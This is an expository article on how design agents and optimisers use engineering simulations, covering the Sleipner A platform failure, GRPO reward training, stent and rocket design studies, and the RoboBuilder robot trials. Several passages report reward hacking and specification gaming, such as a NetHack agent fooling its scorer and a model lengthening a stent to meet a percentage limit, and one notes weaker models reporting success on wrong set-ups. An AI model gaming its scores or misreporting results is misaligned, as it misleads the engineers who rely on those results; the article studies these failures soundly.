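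Researchers also have to notice an exploit before they can report it. Feldt became suspicious because his results were far too good. A flaw that improved a score by 5% might have passed for ordinary progress. When researchers do find a bug, they usually fix it, repeat the experiment and describe only the final version, so further cases go unpublished. The collections may therefore miss many small exploits and make exploits seem more spectacular than they usually are. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI", which may well be true, but 26 selected anecdotes can't establish it. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often such surprises occur.

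The cases suggest that exploits do not depend on a particular search method. Sims's evolutionary algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, and reinforcement learning later produced similar designs in a different simulated environment. Stronger searches may also find flaws that weaker ones miss. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character in the computer game NetHack, using rewards partly derived from a language model. The agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which sometimes made other monsters look like the Oracle and led the scoring program to count a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. A simulator that has caused no trouble with one generation of design agents may therefore still have flaws that the next generation will exploit.

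### Sleipner A

A bad simulation can also mislead engineers when no algorithm is searching for high scores. Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base made of 24 cells, each 12 metres across, and four shafts. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a concrete wall failed and the base sank. Nobody was injured, but the loss was about $700 million. Norwegian Contractors had already designed and built eleven platforms of the same general type.

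The failure began in a tricell, a triangular concrete frame where the cells meet. The finite element analysis had underestimated the shear force there, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next. The underestimate was 47% according to a page of extracts from a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, and "some 45%" according to NAFEMS. On these figures, the real shear was 1.8 to 1.9 times the calculated value.

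A coarse mesh can underestimate the force by that much even if the program has no bugs. The program assumes a simple pattern of deformation within each block, so the stresses it calculates balance the load only approximately, and the mismatch is usually worse in larger blocks. For example, suppose a strip of wall 1 metre wide spans 4 metres between two supports, 60 metres under water. The pressure is about 600 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre, so the total load is 2,400 kN and each support carries 1,200 kN. The shear falls steadily from 1,200 kN at each support to zero in the middle.

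One common type of beam element gives a single shear value for each block, equal to the average over its length. The calculated shear at the support then depends on the mesh:

| Blocks in each half of the span | Calculated shear at the support | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 kN | −50% |
| 2 | 900 kN | −25% |
| 4 | 1,050 kN | −12.5% |
| 8 | 1,125 kN | −6.25% |

Sleipner's tricells were more complicated than this strip, which only illustrates how such an error arises. In the example, a mesh study would have given a warning, because the answer keeps rising as the blocks get smaller. The hand calculation, 2,400 / 2 = 1,200 kN, is a surer check because it uses only the load and the supports. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the original analysis, points out that engineers can calculate the shear in the tricell the same way. NAFEMS also recommends checking the forces at the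 corners of the blocks, which balance the applied load even where the stresses inside the blocks do not.

Engineers used the analysis to decide where the concrete needed steel, so the error left a wall weak where the load was high. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall that failed had no stirrups (steel reinforcement that resists shear) because the analysis had seriously underestimated the load. The tricell could have withstood about 20 more metres of water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall, or if certain other bars had been about half a metre longer. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) attributes the failure to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and the poor arrangement of the reinforcement. With more steel in the wall, engineers might never have discovered the mesh error. A design agent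 that trims material wherever the calculated load is low could make a wall thinner because of such an error.

In October 1991 Norway's state oil company, Statoil, announced that design errors had caused the Sleipner structure to sink (Oil & Gas Journal, *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, 1991). Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors' internal investigation reached the same main conclusion as another inquiry, and that tests on eight full-scale sections confirmed the causes.

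## Experiments scored in simulation: training and steering design agents

Case reports show that a simulator can mislead a search, but they do not measure how much a design agent gains when simulation works. Several research groups have measured this in experiments with a fixed task, a limited number of simulations and a scoring rule written in advance. In nearly all of these experiments, a simulator also produces the final score, so the results show how well an agent's designs perform in simulation but not how many would work if built.

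### How a simulator score becomes a training reward

When a developer trains a language model on simulator scores, the model writes several designs for one task, and the simulator runs each of them. A reward function turns each result into one number, for example by taking off points for sag and weight. A training program then uses these numbers to update the model's parameters.

A common method for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each design with the others written for the same task. *SpecRL* (2026), a study that trained models to write formal specifications for software, gives the formula. If design i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

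Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update favours designs with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one.

This formula cancels out an error that adds the same amount to every score, but its division can magnify an error that favours one design. Suppose seven of eight brackets score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51 only because its mesh was slightly coarser. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. These advantages would be the same if the eighth had scored 10. So when most designs in a group are about equally good, a tiny simulator error can determine what the model learns.

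Before applying GRPO, Van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SciDesignBench*, show the model examples of goals paired with designs that scored well in the simulator, which teaches it the required format. During GRPO, they penalise the model for drifting too far from this starting point. The penalty slows drift towards simulator flaws, but also towards good designs unlike the examples. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on three drug-design tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose from 30% to 41% at modifying molecules for better predicted behaviour in the body, from 24% to 36% at choosing doses, and from 42% to 59% at fitting molecules to a protein.

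The training goals did not overlap with the test tasks, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But the same simulators supplied both the rewards and the test scores. If the model learned to generate molecules that a simulator scores too highly, those molecules would also count as successes in the test.

A single score also often does not show which part of a design failed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, had language models build vehicles and catapults in Besiege, a computer game with simulated physics. Agents that revised their machines therefore gained more from a record of how the machine moved and which parts broke than from the score alone. Reward training, which uses only the score, still improved the best machine that a model with 14 billion weights found in a fixed number of attempts.

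### A language model trained to design rockets

Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to design the kind of hobby rockets that student teams fly in competitions. The model chose a commercial motor, the dimensions and materials of the body, nose and fins, the parachutes and the launch angle. The open-source program RocketPy then simulated the rocket's flight.

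In one task the rocket had to climb to 3,048 metres (10,000 feet). Half of the score depended on the height reached, 15% on cost, 15% on a gentle landing, 10% on landing near the launch site and 10% on not breaking up in flight. In the other task the rocket had to land on a target 5.65 km away, and landing accuracy counted for 75%. The model saw the code of the reward function, the wind and one example design. The best scores out of 100 were:

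| Designer | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 7-billion-weight model | 79.98 | 95.6 |
| Person with several years of student rocketry | 76.57 | 91.6 |
| Best larger model without this training | 75.73 | 71.78 |

The trained model's average score rose from 19 to 76 in the altitude task and from 2 to 94 in the landing task. Training took 50 updates for one task and 84 for the other, with 64 designs per update, or about 3,200 and 5,400 simulated flights. The person had ten attempts, so the comparison is between a thorough search and a brief one, although the person made faster progress per attempt.

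Simonds trained and scored the model on the same two tasks. The results therefore show that reward training can find a good rocket for a given target and wind, as an ordinary optimiser can, but not that the model can now design rockets for other targets.

The reward also weights failures differently than an engineer would. In the altitude task, a rocket that breaks up in flight loses 10 points, the same as an intact rocket that misses the target height by 20%. A rocket that breaks up could still score 90, so the winning score of 79.98 does not prove that the winner stayed intact. In the landing task, Simonds describes structural integrity as worth 15 points. The winner scored 95.6, which is impossible without those points, so it did survive its simulated flight.

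Simonds does not report building or flying any of the rockets. The trained model's best rocket landed 12 metres from the target, but only in a simulated wind that the model knew in advance. During a 200-second parachute descent, a rocket drifts 20 metres further if the wind is 0.1 metres per second stronger than expected. RocketPy has predicted the peak height of real flights to within 2%, which is good for a simulator of this kind but still allows an error of 61 metres at 3,048 metres. Real launches might well rank the designers in the same order, but the 12-metre accuracy would not hold.

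### Training on surrogates

RocketPy is fast enough to run thousands of times. If each simulation took two hours, the 3,200 runs of the altitude task would have taken one processor almost nine months. Developers therefore have a strong reason to replace a slow simulator with a surrogate for training.

Van Dijk and Vrkic sort their 14 simulators by fidelity. Some are mathematically exact, such as the one for layered optical coatings. Others solve a simplified scientific model exactly. The rest, including those for alloys and for a drug's behaviour in the body, are formulas fitted to data, and they name reward hacking as a known risk for these. An equation such as the conservation of energy holds for every design, but a fitted formula may not hold for designs unlike any in its data, even though it still returns a number for them.

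Evidence on how accurate surrogates are outside their own training data comes more from design searches, such as those on WingBench, than from training models against surrogates. The closest training case is Ha and Schmidhuber's video-game controller, which learned entirely inside a surrogate. Neither the searches nor the controller provides a general error rate. The surrogate's accuracy matters most on the designs that the trained model ends up proposing, and nobody can measure that before training starts.

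A developer can check whether the model is learning the surrogate's errors by running a few designs from each stage of training through the slow simulator. If the surrogate's scores keep rising while the slow simulator's scores level off, it is learning those errors. Stopping training at that point is better than correcting the scores afterwards, because by then the model has already learned to produce designs that the surrogate overrates.

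### What simulation-scored benchmarks measure

A benchmark uses simulation to test design agents rather than train them. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine areas, including robotics, structures and computer chips. For each task, a contributor wrote a description, a scoring script that runs the necessary simulation, and a reference design that shows the task can be solved. Academic experts in each field then reviewed the tasks. A design can earn partial credit, but it passes only if it meets every requirement.

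OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.38%, averaged over three attempts per task. It passed 63% of attempts in robotics and 31% in structural design, but no model passed any task in analogue circuit design. These scores are from the first half of 2025, several generations of models ago.

Van Dijk and Vrkic tested newer models in early 2026 on a different set of 520 tasks. The best model solved 29.0% at the first attempt. Feedback from the simulator roughly doubled the success rates, but no model got above 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with a single attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 did best after 20 rounds of feedback, so proposing a good first design and improving it from results are partly separate skills. The two sets of tasks are too different for the percentages to show progress from one year to the next.

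A pass in simulation also means different things in different fields. Simulating a digital filter is close to running the real filter, because the finished product is a calculation. A structural design that passes has only satisfied a model of the metal, joints and loads. An overall pass rate combines both kinds of result, and is least informative about the fields where building something is most expensive.

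Berger and colleagues measured how feedback from the simulator affects their CAD agents' designs. They wrote 20 load cases and varied the size and force in each to make 500 problems. With feedback from finite element analysis, 49 of 83 designs (59%) had a safety factor in the target range of 2 to 5. Without it, when the agents could judge parts only from pictures, 6 of 27 (22%) did. If the feedback made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The percentages reported for each language model are not quite consistent with the pooled figures, but every model did better with feedback.

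Without feedback, most designs that missed the target were too heavy rather than too weak, so feedback mainly helped the agents remove metal. That is useful only if the simulation is right, and at Sleipner it was wrong. The target offers some protection, because a part with a calculated safety factor of 2 would just survive an error as large as Sleipner's, a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The average safety factor was between 4 and 5, which leaves a larger margin, but an agent that got better at saving material would use up that margin.

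Besides meeting the safety factor, designs had to stay within a permitted space. Those by Gemini 3 Flash went outside it in 9% of cases, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 86%. Topology optimisation, an older method that removes lightly loaded material without using a language model, solved the same kind of problem in 19 seconds on average, less time than a single pass through the agents' loop. The agents have the advantage of producing an editable CAD model, while a person has to redraw the output of topology optimisation by hand.

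### The magnesium stent

Starostina and colleagues gave a design agent a problem closer to industrial practice: designing a magnesium alloy stent, with many adjustable values and a slow simulation. A balloon opens the stent inside a blood vessel, and the stent's zigzag struts bend at 60 turning points called crowns. Magnesium alloys tolerate less stretching than the metals used in permanent stents, so whether the stent is damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

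For each of the 60 crowns, a script averages that strain over the five most strained blocks of the mesh. The design's score is the 90th percentile of these averages, a value that only six crowns exceed. Lower is better, and the original design scored 0.1604. The researchers didn't use the single highest strain because it depends heavily on the mesh and on three artificial supports that keep the simulated stent from sliding away. Since the score ignores how far the six worst crowns lie above it, they also checked the worst crown and the worst block separately. A valid design had to be as wide inside as the original, within a small tolerance, shorten barely more than the original when it opened, and use no more metal.

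The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a set of tools, worked on the stent twice. In pilot sessions, while the researchers were still building the loop and adding controls the agent requested, it lowered the score by 26%. In a run that contained nothing from those sessions, it lowered the score by 32%, to 0.1085, with its thirteenth design. The budget was 15 simulations, including one of the original design. The calls to the model cost $19.44, and the run took 35 hours, most of it waiting for simulations.

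Three quarters of the improvement came in the first round, when the agent compared three ideas. Longer legs between the crowns cut the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow inside. Wider crown tips with shorter legs increased the strain. Reshaping the edges of every crown cut the strain by 24%, and the agent refined that idea in the later rounds.

The stent has about 1,650 adjustable values. The agent gave whole families of crowns the same shape instead of searching every value independently, so most of its designs can be described with only 27 to 40 values. A conventional optimiser could search this smaller set more easily, but somebody would first have to tell it which crowns to group. Much of the agent's contribution was working out that grouping from one set of results.

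The researchers fixed the scoring rules before the run, and small tests with single calls to the model show why. They first considered limiting the stent's shortening as a percentage of its length. In two of three answers, the model made the stent longer, which lowers the percentage without improving anything, so they set the limit in millimetres instead. In another test, they removed every physical description from the prompt and left only the numbers. The model then moved a link away from a crown that was loaded by one of the artificial supports, a quirk of the simulation, and the strain score did not improve.

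The results also show a small optimizer's curse. To measure the effect of a new mesh, the researchers rebuilt four designs, each the best of its series. All four scored slightly worse than before, as Starostina and colleagues expected of designs chosen for their high rank. The score of the clean run's winner went from 0.1085 to 0.1088, a change that hardly matters next to an improvement of 0.052.

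The winning stent is only 0.003 mm wider inside than the rule requires, while that width varies by about 0.005 mm from one rebuild to the next. The rebuilt winner still met every limit, but a search that produces designs this close to the limits leaves little margin for the cutting errors in any real stent.

### Did the agent use the simulation results?

A model trained on many texts about stents might improve a stent design without using the simulation results. The first idea did come largely from prior knowledge. When the researchers withheld the strains of the individual crowns, the model still proposed the same kind of change, but about half as large.

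To test the later steps, Starostina and colleagues replayed the clean run to a certain point, then let the agent continue from either the real results or shuffled ones. Shuffling moved strain values between crowns of the same kind, so the results looked plausible but the highest strains were in the wrong places. In each version, the agent had to predict the three most strained crowns of each of six new designs, for a total of 18 predictions.

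With real results, 12 of the 18 predicted crowns were among the five most strained in the simulation. With shuffled results, only one was among the five most strained in the simulation, about as many as random guessing would produce, and 14 were among the five ranked highest in the shuffled data. The agent clearly based its expectations on the numbers it was given.

The evidence about the agent's designs is weaker. When the replay started just before the best design, both continuations with real results reinforced crowns that were truly under high strain, and neither continuation with shuffled results did. Given shuffled results, the agent changed settings that all crowns share rather than simply reinforcing the crowns those results pointed to, and the test cannot explain why. There were only two continuations of each kind at each starting point, each ran for one round, and nobody simulated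 the resulting designs. Starostina and colleagues call the outcome a consistent pattern and not a statistic.

The control supports the claim that the agent learns from simulation, but it also implies that incorrect simulation results would lead the agent to the wrong crown. The agent's errors in predicting the strain score fell during the run from between 0.010 and 0.020 to at most 0.0035. However, it was learning to predict the simulator's output, so a systematic error in the simulator would not have increased these errors.

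### The comparison with Tosca

Starostina and colleagues also optimized the stent with Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving thousands of points on its surface mesh. They used the same number of simulations, 15. Tosca cannot work directly with the percentile score, so its target was the highest stress on the surfaces it could move.

Starting from the original design, Tosca improved the score by 10% at its third simulation and then drifted. Its optimization target kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in small patches next to the links and supports. The set-up held these patches fixed and excluded them from the target. The most strained block reached a plastic strain of 0.47.

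The tensile test behind the material model ends at a strain of 0.1766, so this block's strain was about 2.7 times the largest measured. Beyond the last measurement, the model holds the stress constant at 247.5 megapascals. A block at a strain of 0.2 therefore shows the same stress as one at 0.47, and an optimiser that uses only stress cannot distinguish them, even though the second is far worse. Real metal might have torn before reaching 0.47. Surrogate models have the same weakness outside their training data, but few people would think of this part of the simulator as a surrogate.

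Tosca's run succeeded by its own measure, and its failure showed up only because a separate script scored the whole stent and the researchers compared the strains with the limits of the material data. The best valid design from this run improved the score by 10%, but its worst block was 5% more strained than the original's.

Tosca did better when it started from a simple redesign that the language model had proposed in a single call. It lowered the score by a further 14%, or 12% on a fresh mesh, and ended 20% below the original. This suggests using an agent to find the proportions and a conventional optimiser to refine them. It also makes the first result weaker evidence against Tosca, and Starostina and colleagues accept that an expert might do better with a different target or gentler steps.

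The agent's advantage also depends on the problem. On a single crown with four adjustable values, Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial by fitting a statistical model to past results, cut the strain by 9% to 15%. The language-model sessions that used their full budget cut it by 10% to 22%, but only one of the six language models beat the typical Bayesian run in at least two of its three sessions. The 32% for the stent itself comes from only one clean run with one model, so nobody knows how much of it was luck.

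### The check in a fuller model

The design tested in the fuller stent model came from the pilot sessions and had scored 25% better than the original in the simpler model. The agent never saw the fuller model, by Steglich and Besson, which measures damage by calculating how tiny holes form and grow in the metal.

| Result in the fuller model | Original | Agent's earlier design |
|---|---|---|
| Strain score after crimping and expansion | baseline | 14% lower |
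| Strain in the worst crown | baseline | 24% lower |
| Stent diameter at which the worst spot starts to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Holes at the worst spot, fully expanded | 3.4% of volume | 1.2% of volume |
| Share of the metal past the damage threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | baseline | about 16% higher |

In this model, the worst spot had 63% less damage. But the agent had lowered the peaks by spreading the strain, so more of the metal passed the threshold at which holes begin to join up. The score did not reflect this because it counted only the most strained crowns. Neighbouring crown tips also touched when the stent was fully crimped, which the simpler model could not show.

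Both designs crossed the damage threshold long before full expansion, at about 23 mm. This may be a harsh test, because the simulation used the alloy that accumulates damage fastest in Steglich and Besson's study. Even so, a design that is less damaged than the original is not necessarily strong enough, and the check compared the two designs but did not establish whether either is fit for use.

The 32% design has not had this check. It uses the same general idea as the earlier design, but has longer legs and corrections to individual crowns that the agent made to suit the simpler model, so some of its extra gain may disappear in the fuller model. Starostina and colleagues did not build a stent from either design. The agent warned in its closing summary that the results "are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

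### What a second simulation can catch

The easiest second simulation to run is a mesh study, and it reveals more error than one might expect. Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca on its own example problem, a plate with a hole. Its best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on the coarse mesh that Tosca used and 109.4 on a finer one. The coarse mesh could not resolve a sharp step that the optimiser had cut into the edge of the hole, so the coarse result was 13% too good. Coarse-mesh results for the language models' designs were 4% to 10% too good. On the single crown, a finer mesh reduced one conventional optimiser's gain from 4.8% to 0.4%.

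A model with more physics can catch effects that the simpler one omits, such as the touching crown tips and the crimping force. It can also expose designs that were selected because of errors in the simpler model, but only if the search never used the fuller model's results. Otherwise, the fuller model's errors also affect which designs are selected.

Neither kind of check catches an error that both simulations share. Both stent models stop when the stent is in place, so they could agree and still miss a disadvantage that appears as the magnesium dissolves over the following months. The agent's earlier design could have such a disadvantage because its struts are 0.78 mm wide, compared with 0.96 mm in the original. If corrosion removes 0.1 mm from each side, the agent's struts lose 26% of their width and the original's lose 21%.

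Two models can also share an error when the same person or agent sets up both, because a wrong load or a misread requirement carries over from one to the other. In the stent study, people wrote the set-up, partly because weaker language models had accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. The fuller model came from other researchers and drew on separate tests of the metal under repeated loading, so its agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from a second run by the same team.

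Those tests used specimens of the alloy, not the redesigned stent. Expanding a few stents of each design and looking for cracks would test the geometry, material and manufacturing together. In Nehme and colleagues' trials, 34% of the robots that passed in simulation failed once built, so a good simulated score justifies doing such a test but is a poor substitute for it.

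## Physical trials: controllers trained in simulation and robots designed by agents

Researchers were moving robot controllers from simulation to real hardware by the early 1990s. A controller is the program that decides how a robot's motors move. In most of this work, they changed the controller but kept the same robot, which makes it easier to compare simulation with reality than when every design is new.

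### Moving controllers to real robots

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Roboticists called this mismatch the reality gap, an older name for the sim-to-real gap. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and the reality gap*, tested whether a simulation based on careful measurements could narrow it. Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled machine 5.8 cm across. They began with system identification, which means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real machine. They recorded how the sensors and wheels responded and fitted the constants in their equations to those readings.

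Jakobi and colleagues then evolved controllers for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp, with the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors set to zero, to the level they had measured, or to twice that level. The real robot matched the simulation best at the measured level, where the match averaged 8.0 out of 10 for obstacles and 7.8 for the lamp. The averages were 6.2 and 5.6 without noise, and 6.8 and 5.4 with twice the measured noise. They scored the matches by eye, and each average covers only five controllers.

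Two individual failures show that a search can exploit a simulator that is too noisy as well as one that is too regular. One controller, trained without noise, learned to circle the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly the same way twice, and because the controller was blind on one side, the robot hit objects. Another controller, trained with too much noise, came to depend on it. When the simulated robot faced the lamp, its two light readings were just too low to drive it forward, and only random jumps pushed both over the threshold. The real sensors were steadier, so the real robot jittered from side to side and hardly advanced.

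Domain randomisation trains one controller across many versions of the simulator, each with different values for friction, mass and other parameters. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the objective, which is to find the controller π* that earns the highest average reward:

π* = argmax_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E ( Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

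Here ξ is one set of parameter values, which the program draws at random from the distribution p(ξ) at the start of each practice run. The inner average is the controller's average total reward in that version of the simulator. In it, r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The outer average covers all versions.

Suppose a robot has to push a box, and the friction of the floor may be low, medium or high. A specialised controller always succeeds at medium friction but succeeds only 10% of the time at low or high friction, for an average of 40%. A more cautious controller succeeds 80% of the time on every floor. Training favours the cautious controller if it covers all three levels of friction, but not if it covers only medium friction.

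Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, measured how much randomisation can help. They trained controllers in the MuJoCo simulator to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target with a robot arm, varying 95 parameters over wide ranges, such as a quarter to four times the normal mass of each arm segment. A controller trained without randomisation failed all ten of its trials on the real arm, while the same type trained with it succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. A third controller, also trained with randomisation, had a memory of recent movements from which it could infer how the arm and puck behaved. It succeeded in 89% of 28 real trials, close to its 91% in simulation.

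Peng and colleagues then retrained this best controller several times, leaving out one kind of variation each time. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with the arm's masses fixed, 48% with the puck's friction fixed, 29% with the delay between commands fixed, and 25% without sensor noise. Delays and sensor noise mattered most here, and someone who thinks of a simulator as a model of masses and forces could easily leave both out.

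Researchers who randomise their simulations still need real measurements. According to *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), most successful projects used real-world data to choose their randomisation ranges. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) finds that fixed ranges usually give worse results on the real robot than ranges adapted to it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a large consensus that a more accurate simulator is not enough by itself.

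### Why designs are harder to transfer

System identification requires a machine to measure, but a design agent changes the machine at every iteration, so the simulator has to be accurate for machines that did not exist when it was fitted. Nehme and colleagues note that even recent methods that fit a simulator to video calibrate it for one fixed robot. A simulator fitted to a wheeled car may have accurate values for the grip of the tyres on a board but none for a hook sliding along a rope, so an agent that switches from wheels to a hook would be relying on untested physics.

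The usual form of randomisation in robotics does not solve this either. *General Robot Dynamics Learning and Gen2Real* (2021) observes that most work on dynamics varies the parameters of one target robot, such as its masses and friction, but not how its parts connect or how large they are. A design agent changes those connections and sizes.

A controller can also make up for some modelling error while it runs, as the arm controller with a memory did, but nothing in a robot's design can make up for a beam that is too weak once the robot is on the course.

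Measuring parts instead of whole machines makes the problem easier. If every design uses the same bricks, pins and motors, a measurement of one joint applies to any robot that contains that type of joint. This works less well for effects that depend on the whole assembly, such as the sag of a long frame.

### The RoboBuilder trials

Nehme and colleagues at MIT took this approach in RoboBuilder. Four coding agents built robots from a stock of about 3,000 construction parts of 132 types, including bricks, beams, gears, wheels and motors. The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. Their robots had to cross ten obstacles: a ramp, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, steps, bumps, a seesaw, a wall and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty, with tighter time limits at the harder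 levels, so each agent had 30 tasks.

The robots had no sensors and each followed a list of timed motor commands, so a robot could not correct its course if a wheel slipped. Before simulation, a checking program rejected designs that used parts not in stock, left parts unconnected or made two parts overlap.

An agent had 30 simulations to find a passing design. If it failed, it got another 30 and could add up to four copies of one 3D-printed part it designed. To pass, the simulated robot had to reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. It had to do this from the normal start, from a start 1 mm to the side, and with its commands delayed by 50 milliseconds.

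In simulation, the agents passed 98% of level 1 tasks, 70% of level 2 tasks and 48% of level 3 tasks. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm, given the same parts and 30 simulations per task, passed none. A language model that gave a single answer, with no feedback from simulation, passed at most two of the 30 tasks.

The agents usually kept to one idea. Only 4% of their revisions changed the type of machine, and the first design typically already had at least half the parts of the design that finally passed. An idea that worked only because of a simulator error could therefore survive every revision.

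The agents' 16,427 simulations covered 12,774 distinct robots. The team built 135 robots, about one for every 95 simulated: 26 used to fit the simulator, 87 of the agents' first designs for the benchmark, 18 redesigns, and four robots that each had to attempt all ten obstacles. One of the 87 came from a different task and does not count in the pass rates. The team estimated 240 hours of work, assuming 43 seconds per piece plus half an hour per course for repairs, resets and filming. Both figures come from a single 125-piece robot.

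### Fitting the simulator to real tests

The team's original simulator used public part data and estimates for friction, joint strengths and motor behaviour. Fifteen early designs by agents passed in it. The team built all fifteen, and none crossed the real course in 44 tries. By the formula for small samples, the true share of designs passing in that simulator that could cross the real course is probably below 18%.

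Some of the simulator's numbers were badly wrong. It assumed that a friction pin, a small peg that joins two beams and resists turning, could hold 24.5 newton-millimetres (N mm), but a real one holds about 4.5. A 10-gram weight pulls down with about 0.1 N, so a real pin can hold it about 45 mm out to the side, while the simulated pin could hold it 245 mm out. An agent could therefore design a long arm that stayed level in simulation but drooped on the real robot.

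Other errors came from physics missing from the simulator. On the real courses, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, gears lifted out of mesh and loads shifted on slopes. A battery box also fell off, which varying the simulator's friction values would not have reproduced.

The team assigned Opus 5.5 to improve the simulator. The agent requested simple bench tests, which people carried out. They tilted a course board until a brick slid at 23 degrees. The tangent of that angle gives the friction coefficient, 0.42. They also attached a motor by four studs, the round bumps on top of a brick, and hung bricks from the motor until it came off at 515 grams, or about 1.26 N per stud.

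The agent then compared videos of real runs with simulations of the same runs at matching times. Nehme and colleagues write the aim as

θ₁ = argmin_θ Σᵢ ℓ( S_θ(xᵢ, oᵢ), Oᵢ ),

where θ stands for the simulator's code and parameters, S_θ(xᵢ, oᵢ) is the simulated run of robot xᵢ on obstacle oᵢ, Oᵢ is the video, and ℓ measures how much the two differ. The result also had to agree with the bench tests. In practice, the agent proposed each change and judged whether it helped.

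Many of the changes added physics that videos had shown the simulator lacked. In one video, the motor whined but the wheels never turned, so the agent made loosely built gears slip in the simulator. After the battery box came off on a steep ramp, the agent let simulated stud joints release when overloaded. It also made batteries lose voltage under load and chains skip teeth.

The agent kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the outcomes of the training videos and also remained accurate on a separate set of validation runs. The finished simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 validation runs. The validation result is weaker evidence than a test on unseen runs would be, because the agent used the validation runs to decide which changes to keep. Different simulator settings might also have fitted the videos equally well, since each course had only one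 fixed camera and no forces were measured. The simulator's predictions for later robots, which had no part in the fitting, are a better test.

Opus 5.5 worked on this simulator and also competed in the benchmark that used it, which could have given it an advantage. The physical results show no sign of this, since 67% of its simulated passes at the two easier levels held on the real course, compared with 73% for all four agents. But it had the highest overall score in simulation, and the trials cannot show whether its work on the simulator contributed to that.

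### How many simulated passes held

The agents passed 86 of their 120 tasks in simulation, and the team built all 86 robots:

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed the real course | False-pass rate | Tasks with a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 of 40 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 23% | 75% |
| 2 | 28 of 40 | 19 of 28 (68%) | 32% | 48% |
| 3 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 19 (42%) | 58% | 20% |
| All | 86 of 120 | 57 of 86 (66%) | 34% | 48% |

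The improvement from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 is large, but the two figures come from different designs, so the simulator may not account for all of it. For the early designs, the fitted simulator gave the right outcome in 20 of 22 cases, though the agent had fitted it to videos of those robots.

The false-pass rate is more than twice as high at level 3 as at level 1. The share of passes that hold falls from 77% to 42%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce, although with only 19 robots at level 3, the true share there could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Harder obstacles put more strain on joints and motors, but the false-pass rate could rise even if the simulator were equally accurate at every level, because a smaller share of the candidates work. The agents also searched longer at level 3, where half of the successful runs passed within 22 simulations, compared with 10 at level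 1. The optimizer's curse therefore had more designs from which to produce a false pass.

Robots passed the physical test if they crossed at least once in up to three tries, but this lenient rule made little difference. At levels 1 and 2, 73% of robots passed, while 68% of individual tries succeeded. If every robot had an independent 68% chance on each try, about 97% would have crossed at least once in three tries. Most robots must therefore have crossed on nearly every try or hardly any, so bad luck explains few of the failures.

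Most of the failed robots stalled at a step, edge or wall, fell off, tipped over or ended up hanging under the rope. The causes included uneven assembly, gears fitted too tightly, bending frames and parts that worked loose. A simulation of the intended design cannot show the problems that come from assembly. The team built each design only once, so the trials don't show how often a second copy would have behaved differently.

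Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better. When a robot that crossed was randomly paired with one that failed, the one that crossed had more pieces only about a third of the time. Every extra joint can flex or come loose, but harder obstacles may also need bigger robots, so the number of pieces may not be the cause. A typical robot that passed in simulation used 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the simplest robot that passed the same task. None of the tasks rewarded agents for keeping their robots easy to build.

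The simulator was also a fairly good guide to which working robots were faster, which helps in choosing between designs. Among 48 robots that crossed both in simulation and in reality, the simulated and real crossing times had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This does not help with false passes, which are excluded from the 48 because they crossed only in simulation.

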